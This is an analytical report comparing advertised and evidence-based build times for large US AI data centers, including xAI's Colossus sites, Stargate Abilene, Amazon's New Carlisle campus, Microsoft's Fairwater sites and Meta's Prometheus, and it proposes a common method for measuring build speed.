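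Securities filings are the best public source for what is inside a building. SpaceX's prospectus is the only document that gives chip models, chip counts and megawatts for each cluster at Colossus II. But it gives no start or end dates, and SpaceX filed it more than seven months after the image that Epoch matches to the first cluster.

Photographs from aircraft can show what satellite images miss or what nobody has thought to buy an image of. Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center on 31 March 2025 showed the 35 turbines at Colossus 1. Thermal cameras can also distinguish running machines from idle ones, which ordinary images cannot do. The NAACP used thermal images to show that at least nine turbines were running in Southaven in October 2025. Thermal satellites may soon make such evidence more common. One launched in March 2026 has a resolution of 3.5 meters, which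 should be enough to pick out the heat from a data hall or a row of chillers.

SemiAnalysis sells a data center model that combines satellite images with information from suppliers. Only customers can see the full estimates, so other people mostly cannot check the model. The numbers the firm has published agree well with Epoch's, including the chiller counts for Colossus II in late summer 2025.

SemiAnalysis's customers are probably paying for the supplier information. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, write that SemiAnalysis told its customers on 23 June 2026 about a chip order for 5 to 10 gigawatts of capacity, six weeks before Musk announced his 10-gigawatt target. They also wrongly claim that the same note revealed the construction of Minihard "before anyone else". The Daily Memphian, a local newspaper, had reported the building permit 112 days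 earlier.

### What is visible during a build of a few months

Outsiders have very little time to observe a build that takes three or four months. Low-resolution satellites would pass over the site about 40 times in 122 days, 30 times in 91 days and 21 times in 64 days, and clouds may obscure some of those images. The images would be useful at a greenfield site, where the ground, frame and roof all change quickly, but would reveal little about a retrofit, where the roof looks the same throughout.

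Sharp images are much rarer. From September 2025 to June 2026, Epoch AI's dated entries for Colossus II are 41 to 86 days apart. For Colossus 1, Epoch has only one entry between the implied start and the end of the 122 days. It is dated 11 August 2024 and gives an estimate of 25,000 H100s. The previous entry, 109 days earlier, shows a new road.

The 64-day build at Colossus II could have started and finished between two of Epoch's sharp images, which are 83 days apart. If the second cluster came online between 13 January and 6 April 2026, the 64 days began between 10 November 2025 and 1 February 2026. The February date assumes that the cluster came online on the day of the April image, so the count may well have started earlier. The images show that the second cluster's cooling was far along by January and that the site could run two clusters by April, but not whether the final stage took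 64 days, 40 or 100.

More frequent images would narrow the range. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent sharp image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so photographing a 91-day build every week would cost between a few thousand and several tens of thousands of dollars. That is a lot for a neighborhood group but little for an investor in a cluster that Epoch values at $9.1 billion. Weekly images would still date only the outdoor work. The shortest claimed build times probably run from the arrival of the first rack to the start of the first job, both of which happen indoors.

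Outside researchers also have to know where to look. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. A company that fits out an ordinary warehouse in three months could easily finish before they notice the site, and its own announcement may then be the only evidence of when the work began.

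## Build time claims by other companies

Builders of the other large AI sites in the United States rarely advertise a number of days. Instead, they say they energized a site "within a year", that a project was running "less than one year after it was first announced", or that they finished "ahead of schedule". These claims raise the same four questions as xAI's. Satellite images are better evidence on the first question here than in Memphis, because all the sites below were greenfield and the earliest work was visible from above.

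The Abilene site in Texas is the most advanced in Stargate, a $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Crusoe is building the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Amazon built the New Carlisle site in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a group of linked AI data centers, including ones in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Fayetteville, near Atlanta. Prometheus is Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, where some of the computers sit in tents.

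The dates and capacities in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Prometheus*, and from Epoch's overview of all sites in late November 2026. All capacities are IT power.

| Site | Land clearing begins | First building or buildings operational | Days between | Latest estimate | Planned | Main power source |
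|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 (103 MW) | 483 | 824 MW | 824 MW | Grid and on-site gas |
| New Carlisle | 9 February 2024 | 23 June 2025 (398 MW) | 500 | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 | Probably the grid |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 9 April 2023 | 14 October 2025 (321 MW) | 919 | 636 MW | 636 MW | Not stated |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 14 July 2023 | 16 April 2026 (369 MW) | 1,007 | 369 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 | Grid |
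| Prometheus | 14 April 2022 | 20 September 2025 (76 MW by 14 October) | 1,255 | 676 MW | 1,022 MW in 2028 | On-site gas for the tents |

Some of the latest estimates are less certain than they look. Oracle confirmed 618 megawatts at Abilene on 10 September 2026. Epoch assumes the last two buildings there were running by 1 November, because an earlier building had taken about seven months from a similar state. The 676 megawatts estimated for Prometheus equals Epoch's October forecast for the end of November, so it may repeat that forecast rather than reflect new evidence. The last direct evidence for Prometheus, from 31 August, supported 471 megawatts.

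### Announcements as start events

Crusoe (2025) announced on 30 September 2025 that construction at Abilene had begun in June 2024 and that the first two buildings had power within a year. Crews began clearing the land on 31 May 2024, so this count includes almost all the visible work. Its end point is weaker, because a building can have power before it is fully operational. Oracle delivered the first racks only in June 2025, and Epoch dates the full operation of the first building to around 26 September, 16 months after clearing began. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months for the first two buildings because it counts from the start of vertical construction in September 2024. That was the fastest build Cleanview had measured.

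Amazon counts Project Rainier's build time from its announcement, describing the project as "fully operational, less than one year after it was first announced". News outlets reported the opening on 29 October 2025, so the announcement came no earlier than the end of October 2024. By then, the site in New Carlisle had been under construction for almost nine months. An announcement is a poor starting point for measuring build time because a company can choose when to make it.

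DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) uses another start date, September 2024, and reports that seven buildings were running within seven months. (AWS, or Amazon Web Services, is Amazon's cloud division.) Vertical construction probably began that September. Seven months later would be April 2025, two months before Epoch's date. Epoch only estimated its date by adding its usual allowance of about five months after the roofs were complete, so April is possible. Even if April is right, the time from clearing the site to operation would be about 14 months, twice the advertised figure.

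Microsoft's count for Wisconsin also starts late. On 23 June, Microsoft (2026) announced that its first facility in Mount Pleasant was fully operational. It said that it had announced the project in May 2024 and that nearly 10,000 people had worked on it "over the past two years". Land clearing had begun in July 2023, almost ten months before the project was announced by that account. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* dates the project announcement to 2023 and describes three years of work, which fits the images better.

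At Prometheus, the start date in the table may be unfairly early. In 2022 Meta was clearing land there for a conventional data center building. Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* says Meta had been in the same business park since 2017. Meta added the tents later, and developers that lease space to it put up other buildings. It isn't obvious which of these belong to Prometheus. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch removed five older data centers and one tent from its record of the site, after an industry expert explained that they were not part of the AI cluster. The 1,255 days are correctly counted from when the oldest remaining land was cleared, but they are a poor measure of how fast Meta can build. The tents are a better test because they have their own start dates.

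### Power supply

The Abilene campus began with no usable building but had a 200-megawatt substation dating from 2022, whereas Colossus began with a building and very little electricity. Lancium, the developer that owns the Abilene campus, assembles land and grid connections for large customers, so Crusoe's 16 months exclude the work of obtaining the first connection.

Epoch considers the substation, which was expanded in 2024, large enough for the first two buildings. But it estimates their facility power at about 300 megawatts, so the substation is large enough only if the expansion added a lot of capacity. The first building alone would need about 150 megawatts and could have run entirely on the old connection. Five gas turbines were also in place by September 2025, with five more under construction. Crusoe (2025) had described the turbines in March 2025 as a backup supply, but Epoch AI's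 *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found in April 2026 that the site was using both gas and grid power. The one-gigawatt substation for the rest of the campus was unfinished in January 2026 and looked complete by late July.

In Wisconsin, Microsoft relies on the local utility, We Energies, and writes in *Made in Wisconsin* that it is prepaying for the electrical infrastructure it will use. Epoch's record for New Carlisle mentions backup generators but no power plant, so the main supply is presumably the grid. Neither site seems to have needed the temporary turbines that made the Memphis builds so quick.

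Meta's tents are the clearest case of construction outpacing the power supply. The tents, which Meta calls "rapid deployment structures", are aluminum frames covered in weatherproof fabric. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), they use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators, which makes them faster to build but somewhat less reliable. Crews began clearing land for the northern tents around 1 June 2025. By 14 October, 135 days later, one had a complete roof, and by 18 January 2026 four more did.

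On 31 August 2026, 456 days after clearing began, all twelve northern tents looked finished, but none was operating. Each group of six was waiting for its own gas plant. Epoch expected the first group to start around the end of November and the second in July 2028, when its plant is due, although it calls the later date conservative. If the later date is right, six tents will stand finished for 22 months before they can be used. They may well be empty, because Meta has little reason to install chips that it can't switch on, and Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* puts the price of each chip at about $60,000.

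The southern tents were further along. An infrared drone video from 31 August showed hot roof vents on four of the six tents, and turbines with a capacity of 138.8 megawatts running at the adjacent 200-megawatt plant. The two observations are consistent, since 67 percent of the tents had hot vents and 69 percent of the plant's capacity was running. Hot vents and running turbines are much better evidence of first operation than a finished roof.

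Meta's tents save time on the shell, but the wait for the gas plants delayed the site, and even putting up a tent in a week would not have shortened that wait.

### First buildings and whole campuses

The most common exaggeration about these sites is to pair the first building's build time with the whole campus's capacity. The companies usually avoid stating this outright, but readers can easily infer it from their headlines.

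Crusoe's September 2025 press release is titled "Crusoe announces flagship Abilene data center is live", but its text refers only to the first phase, two of the eight buildings. Even that probably overstated progress. An image from four days earlier shows the first building complete, with cars parked outside, but trucks and construction equipment still around the second. Epoch dates the second building to 24 December, partly from a state filing. Chip deliveries support a date around then. The two buildings hold about 100,000 GB200s, and Converge Digest's *Oracle Delivers Big AI Numbers but with Escalating CapEx and Guidance Pressure* reports that the site had received more than 96,000 by Oracle's second fiscal quarter, which ended in November.

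On the day of the announcement, one of the eight buildings was fully operational, and some early work may have been running in the second. A few months later, an industry award went to what Husch Blackwell, a law firm that worked on the project, calls "Crusoe's 1.2 GW Abilene data center". The judges cited the need for "ludicrous speed". At most a quarter of the 1.2 gigawatts can have been in use at the time. Epoch estimates that the whole campus took until 1 November 2026, 884 days after clearing began.

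Crusoe's 884 days cover two phases, so treating them as the build time of a single project would be just as misleading. In January 2025, Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) described Abilene as a 206-megawatt data center, the size of the first two buildings. On 18 March 2025, Crusoe announced that it had started on the other six. It is fairer to time each phase from its own start, which gives 483 to 572 days for the first two buildings, counted from land clearing, and about 593 days for the other six, counted from the announcement. The second phase was three times as large, so finishing it in roughly the same time is more impressive, although Crusoe missed its deadline for that phase.

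Press reports overstated Amazon's claim about its New Carlisle campus. Amazon called Project Rainier "fully operational" and defined it as nearly half a million of its Trainium2 chips, spread over several data centers. The head of AWS said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of them were running in Indiana, so the claim holds up under Amazon's definition. DataCenterNews then called the campus fully operational, although it reported in the same article that seven of 30 planned buildings were running. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) reported that Amazon had opened the entire campus. Epoch puts the capacity of those seven buildings at 398 megawatts, about a fifth of what it expects the campus to have in 2028. Over the following year, the campus grew to 2.6 times that size.

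Microsoft's Wisconsin site shows the same gap between a building and a campus, as its finished facility has about 16 percent of the capacity Epoch expects there in 2028. The announcement describes it as only the first facility. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also claimed that Wisconsin is now home to "the world’s most powerful supercomputer", which is harder to defend. Epoch estimates the facility at 446,000 H100-equivalents, when New Carlisle already had 686,000. Smith could still be right if the comparison counts only chips that work as one machine. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) describes Fairwater as a single tightly integrated cluster, while New Carlisle is spread over many buildings. Epoch does not measure how well either site's chips work together.

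In Fayetteville, the "whole campus" includes more than one company's project. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) describes Microsoft as the first operational tenant of a much larger development. The developer QTS built the data center, and Epoch counts four buildings as Microsoft's. Two more are under construction beside them for a tenant Epoch could not identify.

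Secondhand summaries can also change the end event. Epoch AI reported in November 2025 that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives nearly the same range as the time from construction to operation, which would greatly overstate how long each site took to open.

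### Why large sites open in stages

Opening in phases is the sensible way to build at this scale. Each of Abilene's buildings has its own chillers and data halls and can run without the others. Epoch estimates that the first building and its chips cost $3.9 billion. If Oracle had waited for the eighth building before switching on the first, that equipment would have sat unused for 401 days while newer chips came onto the market.

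Contracts also encourage building in phases. Oracle doesn't pay for a large data center or buy the equipment to go inside until the developer has delivered it in working order, so it wants buildings one or two at a time, as chips become available. Crews also get faster with practice. Oracle wrote in *From the Q3 Earnings Call* that it was installing several phases in parallel and had cut the time from rack delivery to revenue by 60 percent within months.

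The final size of a campus is also not fixed when construction begins. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan, and Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to use the adjacent 900-megawatt site. In Wisconsin, Microsoft had already graded land for one layout when it switched to another with nine buildings. If a company waited until the whole campus was complete to call a site operational, it might wait indefinitely.

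None of this is deceptive if the company states how much capacity was running on each date it gives. Oracle did this well on 10 September 2026, when its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors that "6 of the 8 campus buildings, representing 618 megawatts" had been delivered. Anyone can check that statement and see from it that two buildings were still to come.

Oracle was less clear about its next Texas site, in Shackelford County, where construction began in the third quarter of 2025. In June 2026, Oracle's *From the Q4 Earnings Call* reported that 115 megawatts of power were available there, more than a month ahead of schedule. No chips were running yet. The developer, Vantage, had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, and Oracle expects to start delivering capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027. A headline calling the site early would have been accurate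 about the electricity but would not have indicated when OpenAI could train a model there.

### Announced dates missed and met

In March 2025, Crusoe said that the first phase at Abilene would have power in the first half of the year, and by its own account it met that date. It expected to complete the second phase in mid-2026. Crusoe (2025) later changed the wording to "energized in mid-2026" and promised "a new bar for the speed". The new target was easier to meet, because a building can be energized before it contains any working chips. Crusoe missed the original target, since fit-out was still going on in four of the six buildings in late July 2026. Two of those four were in service by 10 September, and the last two probably followed in November.

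Oracle came closer to meeting its own, shorter-term forecast. It had delivered 42 percent of Abilene's capacity by 10 June 2026, and The Next Web reports that Magouyrk promised another 35 percent, which would have brought the total to 77 percent. Three months later, the total was 75 percent.

Epoch had expected more by June than Oracle delivered. In April, Epoch reported that four buildings at Abilene were operating, but five days later Oracle posted that the operating capacity was 200 megawatts, or two buildings. Epoch then changed its date for the other two to late May. Oracle's 42 percent comes to about 346 megawatts, less than the 412 that four full buildings would provide, so even the revised date was at least 18 days too early for part of the fourth building.

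Microsoft claims to have finished "ahead of schedule" in Wisconsin but does not say which schedule it means. In September 2025 it expected to complete the building and bring it online in early 2026. It started up the equipment in April, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted that the site was "going live ahead of schedule". It declared the site fully operational in June, 68 days after Epoch's date for that post. April might just count as early 2026, but June is too late.

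The claim makes more sense when compared with an older plan. In March 2025, the plan was to complete the southern buildings and prepare them for operation by late 2026, and Epoch cites a Microsoft spokesperson who said that month that the project was on track. By that schedule, the first building was about half a year early. But Microsoft now gives 2028 as the completion date for its second facility. If that facility is the second of the southern buildings, it will be at least a year late. Epoch, however, expects the second building to be running in February 2027, based on the spokesperson's statement and on how much later land clearing began for it than for the first.

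Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Prometheus would come online in 2026, but it had already begun to in the fall of 2025. The promise in Data Centre Magazine that it would draw more than a gigawatt by 2026 looks impossible to meet. Even if all the tents that Epoch expected by the end of November are running, the site has 676 megawatts of IT power, or about 880 megawatts with cooling at Epoch's typical ratio of 1.3. The next building is not due until January. At the same ratio, Prometheus would pass a gigawatt in April 2027, when Epoch expects the building after that.

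## Comparing builds on a common scale

Crusoe ends its count at first power, Amazon starts its count at an announcement, and SpaceX names no start event. A ranking of the published build times therefore mostly reflects which dates the companies chose. A fair comparison uses the same start event, end event and unit of power for every site, which requires recalculating the build times from dated evidence instead of using the advertised figures.

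### A procedure for comparing builds

1. Start every count at the first visible work on the site, as Epoch AI does. A company can't pick that date to suit its claim, as it can with an announcement.
2. End every count when a stated amount of capacity is in operation, whatever date the company itself calls "operational".
3. State the site type and the power source next to the result. They don't enter the arithmetic, but they often explain it.
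4. Convert every capacity to IT power. Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50 percent above IT power, so a site with 100 megawatts of facility power has only 67 to 83 megawatts for its computers. To convert SpaceX's "compute power", multiply it by 1.14.
5. Give an interval wherever the evidence only places an event between two dates, and carry the interval through to the result.

Comparisons easily go wrong without these steps. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* compares xAI's four months at Colossus 1 with waits of five years or more in other markets. The four months run from the arrival of mobile generators to a working cluster, while the five years are the wait for a grid connection. The two periods start and end with different events.

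Power is a better unit than H100-equivalents for judging construction, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt, an improvement the builder did not make. By Epoch's estimates, xAI added about 760 H100-equivalents a day while building the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 and about 1,190 a day for the first cluster at Colossus II, but it added power at almost the same rate at both sites. Power estimates can also be more stable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising the mix of chips. Its power estimate for the site changed only from 199 to 197 megawatts.

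The same log shows why it helps to record when an estimate was looked up. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered 618 megawatts at Abilene, but Epoch's database listed 421 megawatts there until 28 October. A build rate calculated from the database between those dates would have been about a third too low.

### Three measures and what each one hides

Days to first operation is the time until any part of the site runs computing work, however small that part is. Colossus 1 ran its first job 89 days after the first visible work, when the power on the site could support at most about a third of the planned chips. The figure would have been the same if only a single rack had been running. At New Carlisle, Epoch's first operational date covers seven buildings and 398 megawatts.

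Days to a fixed threshold is the time until a site has a set amount of IT power in operation. A threshold of 100 megawatts, roughly 72,000 H100s at Colossus 1, suits these sites because all of them have passed it. This measure ignores later growth, so a site that stops at 103 megawatts can rank as high as one that goes on to a gigawatt. The choice of threshold can also change the ranking. Colossus 1 reached 100 megawatts in fewer days than Colossus II, but the order probably reverses at 200 megawatts, which Colossus II had reached by day 233 and Colossus 1 only by day 299, according to Epoch. It is best to choose the threshold before looking at the results and then try a second one.

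Average megawatts per day is the capacity in operation divided by the number of days it took to reach it. It covers the whole site but doesn't show when the capacity was added. Abilene averaged 0.93 megawatts a day over 884 days, yet none of its buildings was fully operational for the first 16 months.

Megawatts per day also favors large sites, because crews can work on many buildings at once. The seven buildings at New Carlisle have about 57 megawatts each. If one crew needs 500 days for such a building, it adds

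57 ÷ 500 = 0.11 megawatts a day.

Seven crews working in parallel finish seven buildings in the same 500 days and together add 0.80 megawatts a day. That is seven times one crew's rate, although each building still takes 500 days.

Abilene's rate also rose as the campus grew. The first building works out to 0.21 megawatts a day (103 megawatts over 483 days) and the whole campus to 0.93 (824 megawatts over 884 days), more than four times as much. But Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings took about 16 months each, as long as the first. Company-wide totals exaggerate the effect further. Knuhtsen and colleagues think SpaceX can build about 13 gigawatts in a year and a half, or 24 megawatts a day. It could reach that rate with a dozen sites, each growing no faster than Colossus II's average pace.

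A fixed threshold corrects for this by timing every builder to the same capacity. Two of New Carlisle's buildings would have been enough to pass 100 megawatts, so the other five do not improve its result. The correction is incomplete because a large builder can still concentrate its crews and equipment on the first buildings. The threshold can also understate the speed of a company that opens many buildings on the same day when it could have opened two of them earlier.

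### The Colossus builds recalculated

SpaceX's own capacities and build times give these rates:

- Colossus 1, first cluster: 130 ÷ 122 = 1.07 megawatts a day
- Colossus II, first cluster: 210 ÷ 91 = 2.31 megawatts a day
- Colossus II, second cluster: 220 ÷ 64 = 3.44 megawatts a day

On these figures, xAI more than doubled its speed between the two sites and then increased it by another half. Counting from the first visible work, and using the capacities and dates in Epoch AI's and Epoch AI's records of the two sites, gives a different result for the first clusters:

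- Colossus 1: 139 ÷ 131 = 1.06 megawatts a day
- Colossus II: 239 ÷ 233 = 1.03 megawatts a day

The apparent doubling disappears, almost entirely because the count now starts at the first visible work. This adds nine days at Colossus 1 and, with Epoch's end date, 142 days at Colossus II. The change of unit has little effect, since dividing SpaceX's megawatts by Epoch's days gives 0.99 and 0.90 megawatts per day.

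These rates are less precise than they look. Epoch's end date for Colossus II is the date of a satellite image, and the cluster could have come online up to 41 days earlier, which would raise its rate to 1.24. According to Semafor's sources, the chips at Colossus 1 may not have all run at once until 27 September 2024, which would lower its rate to 0.89. If we also allow for three days of uncertainty about when clearing began, xAI could have built the first cluster at Colossus II anywhere from 5 percent slower to 40 percent faster than the one at Colossus 1.

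The start dates are also uncertain. xAI cleared land next to an existing warehouse, and some of that land may have been meant for later phases. Counting from the purchase of the warehouse makes little difference (239 ÷ 226 = 1.06). To have built twice as fast as at Colossus 1, xAI would have to have started work on the first cluster around 28 June 2025, 113 days after it bought the warehouse. At Colossus 1, the previous owner may have built the road in Epoch's first image. Counting from 3 May instead gives 1.14 megawatts a day.

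xAI did speed up later. The second cluster at Colossus II added 251 megawatts of IT power in the 169 days between the images that Epoch matches to the two clusters, or about 1.5 a day. Because both dates are those of images, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.9, which is still below the 3.44 implied by SpaceX's figures. Epoch then has the site growing by 456 megawatts in the 70 days to 15 June 2026, or 6.5 a day, though crews had put up some of the cooling before that period began. For the site as a whole, the average up to that date is

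946 ÷ 472 = 2.00 megawatts a day.

Epoch's estimate of 1,246 megawatts at the end of November gives nearly the same average, 1.95. Colossus II therefore grew about twice as fast as the first cluster at Colossus 1, but only when xAI was expanding a site it already had.

SpaceX's benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center works out to 100 ÷ 730 = 0.14 megawatts a day. If the 100 megawatts are facility power, which SpaceX does not specify, the rate is only 0.09 to 0.11. How far the first cluster at Colossus II beat this benchmark depends heavily on the measure. On SpaceX's figures, it was 17 times as fast in megawatts per day and eight times as fast in days. Measured from the first visible work to 100 megawatts, it was three to four times as fast. The factor of 17 is the least fair comparison, because it both counts from a late starting point and uses a benchmark for a site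 half the size.

### All the sites in one table

The table adds the other builders, along with a second Amazon site that is probably part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* dates the site's land clearing to 2 October 2023 and the operation of its first five buildings to 23 June 2025. Epoch's current estimate of 284 megawatts presumably covers those five buildings, because dividing it by five gives 57 megawatts per building, the same as at New Carlisle.

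The other addition is a separate row for Meta's southern tents. Baxtel's *Meta* cites city building permits that show construction there starting between April and August 2025. According to Epoch, none of these tents were operating on 18 May 2026, and four were running by 31 August, with about 103 megawatts.

All rows use IT power and count build time from the first visible work, with two exceptions. The tents' build time starts at the first permitted construction in April, and the three rows of SpaceX figures use SpaceX's own counts and units. The power source listed is the one in use when the site opened.

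| Build | Site type | Power source | Days to first operation | Days to 100 MW | First phase, MW per day | Whole site, MW per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, SpaceX's figures | Retrofit | Mobile generators, some grid | not given | not given | 130 ÷ 122 = 1.07 | not given |
| Colossus II, SpaceX's figures | Retrofit | Mobile turbines | not given | not given | 210 ÷ 91 = 2.31 | not given |
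| SpaceX's benchmark | Greenfield | Not stated | not given | about 730 | 100 ÷ 730 = 0.14 | not applicable |
| Colossus 1 | Retrofit | Mobile generators, some grid | 89 | 110–156 | 139 ÷ 131 = 1.06 | 340 ÷ 454 = 0.75 |
| Colossus II | Retrofit | Mobile turbines | 145–233 | 192–233 | 239 ÷ 233 = 1.03 | 946 ÷ 472 = 2.00 |
| New Carlisle | Greenfield | Probably the grid | 417–500 | 417–500 | 398 ÷ 500 = 0.80 | 1,037 ÷ 983 = 1.05 |
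| Abilene | Greenfield, substation in place | Grid and on-site gas | 366–483 | 483 | 103 ÷ 483 = 0.21 | 824 ÷ 884 = 0.93 |
| Madison Mega Site | Greenfield | Not stated | 630 | 630 | 284 ÷ 630 = 0.45 | same |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Greenfield | Not stated | up to 919 | up to 919 | 321 ÷ 919 = 0.35 | 636 ÷ 1,162 = 0.55 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Greenfield | Grid | 1,007 | 1,007 | 369 ÷ 1,007 = 0.37 | same |
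| Prometheus | Greenfield | Not stated | 1,255 | 1,280–1,375 | 368 ÷ 1,375 = 0.27 | 471 ÷ 1,600 = 0.29 |
| Prometheus, southern tents | Greenfield | On-site gas | 384–517 | 384–517 | 103 ÷ 384–517 = 0.20–0.27 | not applicable |

The single numbers are also estimates. Epoch dated the first buildings at New Carlisle and Madison to the same day because it allowed five months after roof completion for both. The two results therefore differ by 130 days only because Amazon cleared the land at different times. The lower limit for New Carlisle comes from DataCenterNews, which reported that seven buildings were running within seven months of September 2024.

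The whole-site column follows Epoch in counting buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart), even if no network connects them. The column therefore measures how fast a company adds capacity in one place, which may be faster than it can enlarge a single cluster.

Abilene's first building is the best example of why the measure matters. Its rate was 0.21 megawatts per day, compared with 0.37 for Microsoft's first building in Wisconsin, but Abilene reached 100 megawatts in less than half the time. Abilene's rate is lower because Epoch's first operational date covers one 103-megawatt building, and the Wisconsin building is more than three times as large.

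The tents reached 100 megawatts only slightly faster than conventional buildings, if at all. They took 384 to 517 days, partly because they had to wait for their gas plant, while the first building at Abilene took 483 days.

xAI's strongest result is at a much higher threshold, 800 megawatts. By Epoch's estimates, Colossus II passed it between days 403 and 472, New Carlisle between days 732 and 773, and Abilene between days 833 and 884. All three sites had many crews working in parallel by then, so size explains less of the difference. Knuhtsen and colleagues believe that SpaceX "may be" the fastest data center builder in the world, ahead even of Chinese companies. It is clearly the fastest among these American sites, but testing the rest of the claim would require comparable dates for Chinese sites.

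The power source is still part of the explanation. The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site was connected to the grid on 1 December, 641 days after clearing began. If xAI had waited for that connection, Colossus II would have reached 100 megawatts later than New Carlisle and Abilene, although xAI might then have pushed for an earlier connection.

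### Should a retrofit be compared with a greenfield build?

The objection to comparing retrofits with builds on bare land is that a count starting at the first visible work covers much more on bare land, where it includes the foundations, frame and roof. At Colossus 1 those date from 2013 and at Colossus II from 2023, long before either count begins. A company can also begin a retrofit indoors, where satellites can't see, so the first visible work may not be the first work. The number of large empty buildings with suitable land and gas supplies nearby is also limited, so a company can't rely on repeating the result.

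Greenfield sites also start from different points. Abilene had a 200-megawatt substation before Crusoe cleared the land. At Colossus 1, the first new substation came into service about a year after construction began, so an existing substation can be a bigger head start than an existing building. A strict rule against head starts would exclude Abilene too, and soon leave nothing to compare. Finding a usable building or a site with a power connection is also part of building quickly.

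An adjustment can test how much the shell matters. Minihard's shell took roughly 104 to 149 days. Adding that to the days each retrofit took to reach 100 megawatts gives

- Colossus 1: 214 to 305 days
- Colossus II: 296 to 382 days

Both Colossus builds are still faster than New Carlisle, at 417 to 500 days, and Abilene, at 483. The lead is secure for Colossus 1 but less so for Colossus II, because its warehouse has about three times the floor area planned for Minihard and its shell could well have taken longer to build than Minihard's. If the shell had taken 184 days, the slowest estimate for Colossus II would match the fastest for New Carlisle.

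Retrofits and greenfield sites can reasonably share one table if the table labels them and the reader knows roughly how many days the existing shell saved. Unadjusted days are the right measure of who gets chips running soonest, while adjusted days are a better measure of who builds fastest. The two measures happen to give the same ranking.

The Minihard building may soon provide a more direct comparison. In November 2026, Epoch added 300 megawatts to its estimate for Colossus II, most likely for part of Minihard. If so, xAI passed 100 megawatts there within 272 days of the report of its building permit, much faster than at any other greenfield site in the table. However, that count starts at a permit, and the building had a working power plant nearby, so the figure should be labeled separately.

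## Record builds and ordinary builds

Colossus 1 reached 100 megawatts within about five months, while the six conventional greenfield sites took about 14 months or more. Its short build time does not necessarily mean that other projects will speed up, because a record is the fastest result among many projects and can fall simply because companies start more of them. Companies also tend to publicize their fast projects and not their slow ones.

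### How a record can fall when nobody builds faster

Suppose that build times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Let the median be 24 months and the standard deviation of the logarithms 0.4, so that about two thirds of projects take between 16 and 36 months. The lowest of 50 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.25 standard deviations below the middle. The fastest of 50 projects should therefore take about

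24 × e^(−0.4 × 2.25) = 9.8 months.

If the median build time stayed at two years, the fastest of ten projects would take about 13 months and the fastest of 200 about eight, so the record would fall as the industry grew. If the number of projects instead stayed at 50 and the median fell to 19 months, the expected record would also be about eight months. Readers therefore can't tell from a record alone whether the industry has become faster or larger.

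These numbers are only illustrative. Replacing them would require a list of every project started in a given period, including unfinished and abandoned ones, with the same start and end events for each. The spread matters as much as the median, since a standard deviation of 0.6 would bring the fastest of 50 down to about six months. As a rough check, the six greenfield sites have a median time to 100 megawatts of about 25 months, and the standard deviation of the logarithms is about 0.4. This suggests the assumptions are not far-fetched, but six famous sites are far too few to establish them.

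On these assumptions, fewer than one project in 10,000 would be as fast as Colossus 1, so luck and selection are a poor explanation for its speed. It was mostly a different kind of project, with an existing building shell and rented generators. Its relevance to ordinary projects depends on whether other builders can get these too.

Even within one company, the fastest project can be misleading. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, reports in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) that Meta's tents were the fastest build among projects due in 2025. But Meta's 11 projects in the same data took longer on average than the industry's. Slow projects get less publicity. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, found that 26 percent of the capacity expected in 2025 was late and that another 10 percent of projects had pushed back their dates.

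### Measured build times

Several groups have published times for ordinary builds, using different start and end events. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) gives one such time. It is a white paper from the University of Oxford's Smith School and Marex, a commodities broker.

| Source | Start and end events | Build time | Sample | Who pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
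| Epoch AI | Land clearing to 1 GW of facility power | About 13 to 29 months | Three of the largest US sites | Nonprofit; the data are free |
| SynMax | First structure to completed construction | Median of about 14 months | Projects under weekly satellite monitoring | Subscribers, including capacity planners |
| Sightline Climate | Not stated | 12 to 18 months, "typical" | Data centers over 50 MW announced since 2024 | Energy companies and investors |
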